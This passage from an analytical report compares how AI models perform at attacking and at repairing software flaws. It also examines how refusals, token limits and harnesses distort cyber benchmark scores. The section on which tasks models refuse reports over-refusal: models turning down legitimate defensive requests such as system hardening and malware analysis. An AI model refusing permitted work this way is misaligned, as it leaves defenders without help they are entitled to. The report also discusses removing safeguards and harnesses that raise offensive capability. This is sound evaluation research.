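Those results come from an early 2025 model. Shen and colleagues had 11 newer agents patch 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. They tested the patches first with the input that had exposed each flaw, then with other crashing inputs, and finally with ordinary inputs and unit tests to check that the program still worked correctly. The top three agents passed more than 97% of tasks on the first check and 75% to 82% after the second, but only about half after all three. Across all 11 agents, about 45% of the patches that passed the first check later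 failed, so using that check alone inflated the success rate by a factor of 1.83.

| Patches | Checks already passed | Stricter check | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, planted flaws | Build, crashing input, functional tests | Two expert reviewers | 38% |
| MultiRetrieval, planted flaws | Build, crashing input, functional tests | Two expert reviewers | 46% |
| 11 agents, PatchBench | One crashing input | More crashing inputs, normal behaviour, unit tests | About 45% |

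PatchBench is deliberately hard. It includes only flaws whose correct fix lies outside the functions that were running when the program crashed, because agents tend to patch near the crash. On SEC-bench, an easier set of 300 tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex passed 97.3% of tasks with one crashing input, and 81% of its patches changed a function involved in the crash. A larger budget didn't solve PatchBench's hard cases, since performance levelled off well below five times the normal budget and 67 of the 213 flaws were not fixed by any agent.

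Memorised fixes may also inflate the easier scores. On SEC-bench, an average of 25% of agents' patches closely resembled the developers' own. Some of these could match without memorisation, because a flaw such as a missing length check has only a few natural fixes. PatchBench reduces the problem by moving old flaws into newer versions of the code and altering the surrounding lines.

BountyBench's patches have not had such a review, and BountyBench acknowledges that some may be incomplete or break other parts of the program. If they failed as often as those of Claude Code and MultiRetrieval did, the patching score of o3 in Codex would fall from 90% to between 49% and 56%, close to its exploitation score of 47.5%. Claude Code's patching score would fall from 87.5% to between 48% and 54%, slightly below its exploitation score. Only o4-mini would still score clearly higher on patching than on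 exploitation. These estimates are rough because BountyBench has different kinds of flaws, but they show that patching's lead in 2025 could have come largely from lenient checks.

### Attack and repair on the same bugs in 2026

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent comparison. Three systems tried to both attack and repair the same 209 publicly known memory flaws, with the same crash information for both tasks.

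| Model | Harness | Attacks that worked | Repairs that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenCode | 201 (96%) | 178 (85%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Code | 167 (80%) | 120 (57%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenCode | 161 (77%) | 175 (84%) |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were clearly better at attacking than at repair. GPT-5.3-Codex, the older of the two OpenAI models, did better at repair, but the difference is small enough to be chance. The two OpenAI models ran in the same harness, and GPT-5.5 had 83% fewer attack failures than GPT-5.3-Codex but only 9% fewer repair failures. On these flaws, attack skill overtook repair skill within a few months.

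A repair counted as successful if it built and stopped the observable signs of the attack, without functionality tests. This lenient check can't explain the result, because stricter tests would probably have lowered the repair scores further.

The attacks were also held to an easy standard, since they only had to reproduce the observable signs of a flaw. That probably takes much less skill than using the flaw to take control of a program. On ExploitGym, where Wang and colleagues required that control, GPT-5.5 succeeded on only 13% of flaws. Models can therefore be better at triggering flaws than at repairing them, but still worse at building complete exploits than at either. Nobody has tested models on both full exploits and strictly checked patches for the same large set of bugs.

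Repair difficulty also depended on the kind of flaw. Opus 4.7 exploited all 20 use-after-free flaws, in which a program keeps using memory it has already released, but repaired only 11. An attacker has to make the program misuse the memory only once, while whoever repairs the flaw may have to work out which part of the program should own that memory throughout its lifetime.

Heldt and colleagues also used five test environments whose flaws had no public fixes, so the models could not have memorised the answers. Scores ranged from 0 to 1, with partial credit. Attack scores were higher than repair scores in three environments, and in two of those every system scored 0 on repair. Repair scores were higher in the other two, by 0.17 and 0.06.

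Whether attack or repair scored higher also varied by system. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.60 for attack and 0.22 for repair, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 0.13 and 0.23. Repair scores were low for all seven systems, at most 0.32, and exceeded attack scores only for the three systems that did very badly at attacking. Sol's attack score is surprisingly low given its results on other tests, and refusals may be part of the reason. On separate cryptographic tasks, repair scores were higher than attack scores in both environments, possibly because replacing a misused algorithm is easier than breaking it.

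These results undermine the idea that models patch well simply because patching is coding. Coding tools clearly helped in 2025, but writing a patch also requires knowing what the program is meant to do and which other inputs could reach the same flaw. Passing tests is weak evidence that a model knows either. The results don't prove that patching lags behind other software engineering, because SWE-Bench Pro also relies on unit tests, and expert reviewers might reject many of the solutions it accepts too. Checking patches more strictly than other code could make patching appear to lag even if it doesn't.

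### From a written patch to an installed one

A model can write a patch in minutes, but someone has to decide whether to trust it. Zhang and colleagues spent two person-weeks reviewing the patches from the two simpler agents, and the failure rates they found were too high for a maintainer to safely accept such patches without reading them. Attackers may also find flaws that the reviewer missed. Heldt and colleagues tested whether a second exploit would work after a defender had stopped the first. It worked in 92 of 524 checks (18%), but this is not a failure rate for finished patches because some checks involved unfinished work and many were not independent.

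Having the model review its own work may not help much. GPT-6 Sol's repairs averaged 0.28 with both structured and generic self-review. But some of the generic runs also had hints about the flaw's location, so structured review may have made up for having less information.

Meanwhile, models are finding flaws faster than people can fix them. A post archived by Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, records the first totals on Anthropic's disclosure dashboard, and Anthropic published newer ones in November:

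| Date | Reported to maintainers | Patched | Reported but not known to be patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2026 | 1,596 | 97 | 1,499 |
| 2 November 2026 | 5,087 | 629 | 4,458 |

The backlog roughly tripled in just over five months. The number of reports grew by about 150 a week and the number of patches by about 23. Some reports will be false alarms that need no patch.

In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the usual 90 days that maintainers get before details become public, Anthropic might have missed patches released without an announcement, and maintainers were overloaded. The first reason no longer applies to reports sent by 22 May, whose 90 days ended by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, about 61% of them would still have had no known patch in November. Anthropic has since removed duplicates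 from its totals, so the true share may be lower, but the 90-day deadline clearly doesn't explain all of the delay.

Anthropic also said in May that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average. Only 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported by then had patches, so the average covers the quickest cases. The count of patches is uncertain because the dashboard showed 421 in September, about twice as many as Garrity counted in Anthropic's ledger.

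By November, Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of the 6,009 findings that outside firms had confirmed to maintainers. Not all of the rest need reporting, but Anthropic says many confirmed bugs remain unreported because of limited capacity. Delay can also waste work. Garrity counted 18 findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic's report arrived.

Organisations that own their code can patch it much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic, companies used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the first three weeks of its Claude Security product, largely because they were fixing their own code and did not have to wait for volunteers. Anthropic doesn't say how those patches were checked, and Opus 4.7 repaired only 57% of the 209 flaws in the comparison by Heldt and colleagues.

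Even a correct, released patch protects only the users who install it, and Anthropic's count of patches doesn't measure how many have. Attackers can also use a released patch to find the flaw it fixes, so slow installation becomes more dangerous as models get better at writing exploits. At Calder Freight, a patch for the parcel-tracking software might have been available for months, but nobody was maintaining the site.

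## How refusals and weak test setups distort the measured gaps

A model can fail a hacking task because it lacks the skill, because it refuses to help, or because the test gave it too few tokens or poor tools. All three result in a score of zero, but only a lack of skill means that a subskill lags behind coding. The other two causes distort the measured gaps because they lower some scores more than others. Models refuse most often when a task sounds malicious, so refusals lower scores for evasion much more than for ordinary programming. A small token budget can be enough for a short puzzle but not for a long attack on a network.

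### When a refusal counts as a failure

Suppose a model refuses a share r of the tasks in some subskill and solves a share s of those it attempts. If evaluators count refusals as failures, then:

score = (1 − r) × s

Suppose a model refuses 40% of evasion tasks and solves 80% of the rest, for a score of 0.6 × 80% = 48%. If it also solves 80% of equally hard coding tasks and refuses none, evasion seems to lag by 32 percentage points, even though the model solves the same share of the tasks it attempts in both areas.

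Dividing the score by (1 − r) recovers the 80%, but only if the refused tasks were no harder than the others. Without that assumption, the model's success rate could be anywhere from 48%, if it would have failed every task it refused, to 88%, if it would have solved them all.

*Beyond Success Rate* counted refusals separately in July 2026. It ran each of 39 Cybench challenges three times per model, with a limit of $2.10 per run. The testers used the models through commercial services with the usual safeguards, though OpenAI had verified the testers' account before some of the GPT-5.6 runs. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

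| Model | Runs refused (of 117) | Score | Solved, of runs not refused | Possible score without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 94.1% | 110 of 110 | 94–100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 86.4% | 101 of 117 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10 | 79.5% | 93 of 107 | 79–88% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5 | 76.2% | 89 of 112 | 76–80% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 39 | 65.8% | 77 of 78 | 66–99% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 106 | 9.4% | 11 of 11 | 9–100% |
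| Claude Fable 5 | 117 | 0% | None attempted | 0–100% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored far lower than GPT-5.5 on hacking challenges because of refusals, and it solved every challenge it didn't refuse. On a defensive test, in which models answered questions about the logs of two attacks on an invented company, Sol refused nothing and scored 91.4%, while Fable 5 refused 5 of 93 runs and scored 88.4%. The defensive questions are public, so the models may have memorized some answers, but the low refusal counts still show that both models will attempt this kind of work.

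The counts in the table are approximate because the software recognised refusals partly by phrases of apology or inability. A model that tried, gave up and said it couldn't find the flag might therefore count as refusing. This error can't explain Fable 5's result, since Fable 5 never used a tool, but it could make Terra look better than it is.

### Which tasks models refuse

Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, examined 2,390 requests from a competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024, with their ordinary safeguards, each gave a single reply to the requests they received. Every request was legitimate, yet the models refused 12.2% of them:

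| Defensive task | Refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening (removing weaknesses) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | None |

Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as other requests. By the study's percentages, only about 5% of requests contained such words, so these accounted for about an eighth of refusals. A classifier that used the whole meaning of a request predicted refusals well, while one that relied on key phrases did little better than chance. Refusals therefore seem to depend on how closely a request resembles an attack, not just on its vocabulary.

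These refusal rates may be too high, because Campbell and colleagues counted vague, generic advice as a refusal, and a model may give such advice when it doesn't know the answer. The competition also tested defenders, so the percentages can't be used to correct scores on offensive subskills. But they show that refusal rates can differ by over 40 percentage points between tasks in the same field.

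Refusals had almost no effect on some earlier tests. In PentestEval, Yang and colleagues found six refusals in 648 runs, all when models had to write or revise an exploit rather than gather weaknesses or choose which to attack. The researchers repeated the refused runs instead of counting them as failures, so refusals can't explain the low scores of those 2025 models. Repeating runs wouldn't work with Fable 5, however, because it would probably refuse again.

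Booz Allen's intrusion test, which it reported in August 2026, contains the clearest refusal of an evasion task. When told to be stealthy, OpenAI's general model declined to help with quiet privilege escalation, evading defences or extracting login credentials. OpenAI's cyber-tuned model carried out the same task. A model can therefore lose its score in three subskills because of a single instruction to stay hidden.

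The two models were presumably GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5-Cyber, the only OpenAI models in Booz Allen's ranking. If so, the refusal probably had little effect on the ranking, because Sol's intrusion score was higher than GPT-5.5-Cyber's. Booz Allen doesn't give the safeguard settings or say how often the refusal occurred. It also doesn't say whether the model that didn't refuse stayed unnoticed, so the comparison shows that the models differ in what they refuse, not that either is good at evasion.

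### What "safeguards off" can mean

Some developers remove refusals before testing, as with the two Astra models on AISI's Zero Energy range. But safeguards include both filters and refusal training, so removing only the filters may change very little.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often its models completed requests for advanced attack work, including exploit chains, bypassing logins and privilege escalation:

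| Model and setting | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters on | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, filters off | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, for approved security workers | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, for approved security workers | 95.0% |

OpenAI built GPT-5.6-Cyber from Sol and trained it to refuse less and to perform better on some specialised tasks. With filters off, Sol still refused nearly all the requests in OpenAI's test. An evaluator who reports only that safeguards were off may therefore have removed almost none of the refusals. OpenAI chose risky requests for this test, so Sol presumably refuses much less everyday security work.

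Refusal rates on one test can't be used to correct scores on another. With its filters off, Sol refused 98% of the requests above but did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitBench, where each model had 300 turns. The difference shrank when OpenAI doubled the turns. GPT-5.6-Cyber did better than Sol on ExploitGym, but its extra training may have improved its skill as well as its willingness, so comparing even these closely related models doesn't isolate the effect of refusals.

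Defenders' complaints suggest that refusals are also a problem outside tests. Many defenders have encountered high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*. OpenAI acknowledges that researchers encountered persistent refusals even with GPT-5.5-Cyber. Neither account breaks the complaints down by subskill, and people who get the help they need have less reason to complain.

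### Token limits and long attacks

A token limit can make a model seem unable to connect the steps of an attack when it has only run out of tokens. Suppose a model needs one million tokens for each step and never makes a mistake. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, it would solve every one-step task and fail every five-step one.

AISI used a limit of 2.5 million tokens and a simple harness to measure its cyber time horizons, but allowed up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges. The low limit keeps results comparable over time. Without it, the strongest models solve so many tasks that AISI can't calculate a horizon. AISI acknowledges that the limit leads it to underestimate what the models can do.

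The token limit causes hacking ability to be greatly understated. AISI later estimated that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lengthens the best models' 80% horizon on cyber tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. If such a model had a coding horizon of 14 hours, that horizon would be 7 times its cyber horizon at the lower limit. With coding horizons doubling every 4.2 months, hacking would seem to be about 12 months behind. At the higher limit, the lag would disappear. But a larger budget might also lengthen the coding horizon, so raising only the cyber budget could hide a real lag.

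The token limit also affects how fast progress appears, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. Cyber horizons double every 40 to 50 days at 50 million tokens, compared with every 67 to 91 days at 2.5 million, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. Both rates are much faster than the 4.2-month doubling time for software, but the software figure covers a longer period and comes from METR's own tests, so the comparison doesn't establish that hacking has overtaken coding.

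In a June 2026 study, McFadyen and colleagues compared how larger token budgets affect coding and cybersecurity scores, using similar simple harnesses. Coding seems to have little left to gain. Raising the budget on SWE-Bench Pro from a typical maximum of 16 million tokens to 30 million added only 0.3 percentage points, and raising it on TerminalBench from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3. But in cybersecurity, all ten models' scores on AISI's CTFs were still rising at 50 million tokens, as were three of five models' scores on The Last Ones at 100 million.

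TerminalBench has more to gain than its 1.3 points suggest, because its budget grew by only 37%. The gain can be rescaled to a tenfold increase in tokens:

gain per tenfold increase = gain ÷ log₁₀(new budget ÷ old budget)

This gives about 9 points for TerminalBench and 1 for SWE-Bench Pro. All six models were still improving on TerminalBench at the highest budget. Some coding tests, like hacking tests, therefore benefit from more tokens.

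The failed attempts on the two coding tests also ended differently. When models received feedback on their answers, about 39% of failures on TerminalBench came from running out of tokens, compared with about 1% on SWE-Bench Pro, where models usually began repeating the same answer. More tokens help when a model still has something useful to try. A long intrusion usually offers many things to try, which may be why models do better on cyber ranges with large token budgets.

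### How much a better harness can add

After testing 18 models without a special harness, Booz Allen gave a Claude Sonnet model an attack harness and reported that the model then rivalled Claude Mythos. Booz Allen says relatively simple software was enough for less capable models to take full control of the network.

The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* puts the improvement at 67 points, the difference between Claude Sonnet 5's score of 13 and Mythos's 80. That is probably too high. Half of each score comes from finding flaws in compiled programs, where Sonnet scored 0 and Mythos scored 74. Booz Allen describes the harness as a tool for linking the steps of an operation, so the comparison may cover only the intrusion half, where the two models were 59 points apart. Booz Allen doesn't report Sonnet's score with the harness, the number of runs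 or the token budget.

A harness can also contain knowledge that the model lacks. If it supplies a plan for crossing a Windows network, the combined system may succeed even though the model is no better at planning. Where the plan came from matters little to the network's owner, but it matters for deciding which skill the model lacks. The Next Web notes that Booz Allen published the ranking alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks, so the company benefits if people think cheap software makes ordinary models dangerous.

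Better harnesses had already shown that several scores from earlier models were too low. Earlier studies reported success rates of 29% and 72% on InterCode-CTF, a set of hacking puzzles at high-school level. *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported 95% with better instructions, ordinary tools and several attempts. The agent solved many puzzles in one or two turns. Some of the gain may come from the extra attempts or from newer models, but the early results clearly understated what models could do.

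A better harness can even reverse the order of two subskills. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) describes what happened when Google's Project Zero team changed the agent used on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark from Meta:

| Task | Original result | With the changed agent |
|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow (writing past the end of reserved memory) | 5% | 100% |
| Advanced memory corruption | 24% | 76% |

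In the original results, models appeared worse at buffer overflows than at advanced memory corruption. With the changed agent, they solved every buffer overflow task, so the apparent weakness came from the setup.

Cybench shows a smaller effect. Zhang and colleagues said their own harness was far from the best possible. Using a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and up to 100 steps, the American and British AI safety institutes averaged 26.5% and solved a task that had taken experts 75 minutes. In the original tests, no model solved a task that had taken experts more than 11 minutes. Zhang and colleagues still thought the remaining failures came from weak reasoning and a lack of security insight, because no setup that they knew of solved the tasks that took experts hours. Models from 2026 have solved nearly all of Cybench.

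Harnesses can raise scores on coding tests even more than on hacking tests, because developers have put great effort into coding products such as Codex and Claude Code. On BountyBench, Codex raised o3's patching score far more than its exploitation score. Comparing a model's coding in one of these products with its hacking in a bare terminal would partly measure how much work went into each setup.

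### Which gaps survive correction

The main results differ in almost every setting that matters:

| Result | Safeguards | Limit | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench and log tests in *Beyond Success Rate* | Usual safeguards | $2.10 per run | Same simple design for all models |
| ExploitBench, run by OpenAI | Filters off for Sol; GPT-5.6-Cyber trained to refuse less | 300 or 600 turns | OpenAI's own version of the test |
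| Cyber horizons from AISI | Not stated | 2.5 million tokens, later 50 million | Simple |
| Ranking by Booz Allen | Not stated | Not stated | None, except in the Sonnet test |

Correcting for refusals and weak test setups shrinks the apparent lag in multi-stage attacks more than any other. Small token budgets and bare harnesses make long operations look harder than they are. The strongest models have completed whole cyber ranges when AISI gave them enough tokens and, on Zero Energy, disabled their safeguards. The 2024 evidence of weak exploitation skills had similar problems, and results from later models have largely superseded it.

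Refusals and weak test setups are less likely to explain why models have trouble finding hidden entry points. In AgentCyberRange, Liu and colleagues tested each model with and without hints in the same harness, so a poor harness or a general reluctance to attack would have lowered both scores. GPT-5.5 still succeeded twice as often with the location hint, though there is no matching test on ordinary software to compare this with.

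In Semgrep's test on access-control flaws in source code, a better harness greatly raised Sol's recall, so a weak test setup may explain part of the measured gap. But if the harness raised recall by choosing which code to read, the model has a real weakness in searching.

The measured gap in evasion is the hardest to correct. Irregular doesn't report the safeguard setting or token budget for its flat scores, and hiding is the sort of task that models refuse. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, so scores on Irregular's few evasion tasks could have stayed flat by chance. The honeypots in AgentCyberRange caught models that were attempting the attack, so refusals can't explain those mistakes.

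### The controls a fair comparison needs

For each subskill, evaluators should publish the shares of tasks the model refused, solved, and attempted but failed, along with which safeguards were active. Testing the same model with and without those safeguards would show the difference between what the public can get it to do and what it is able to do. If the model still refuses some tasks, reporting the lowest and highest possible scores is more honest than reporting a single corrected figure.

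Coding and attack tests also need token budgets that cover the same range. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting a curve of success against tokens, which shows whether a model was still improving when the test ended. Equal limits can still be unfair if the attack tasks are longer, so the two sets of tasks also need similar human completion times. Evaluators rarely publish enough detail to check this. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 sources for coding, mathematics, medical and general-knowledge tests, and 42 gave no token limit.

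Large token budgets are affordable for short tasks. With a limit of 50 million tokens, runs cost AISI about $10 on average, so five attempts at each of 71 tasks would cost roughly $3,500 per model. AISI and Irregular suggest finding the budget at which the cost per success is lowest. A smaller budget cuts off attempts that would have succeeded, and a much larger one mostly prolongs attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest-cost budget helps estimate what an attack would cost, but it may be too small to find the limit of a model's ability.

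Matching the effort put into harnesses is harder, because effort has no natural unit. One team could spend equal time improving a coding agent and an attack agent, then test both on unseen tasks. The team should also report results with a plain harness and allow the same number of attempts in each field. Otherwise, an evaluator could make hacking look as good as coding by giving the model ten tries at each attack and one at each program.
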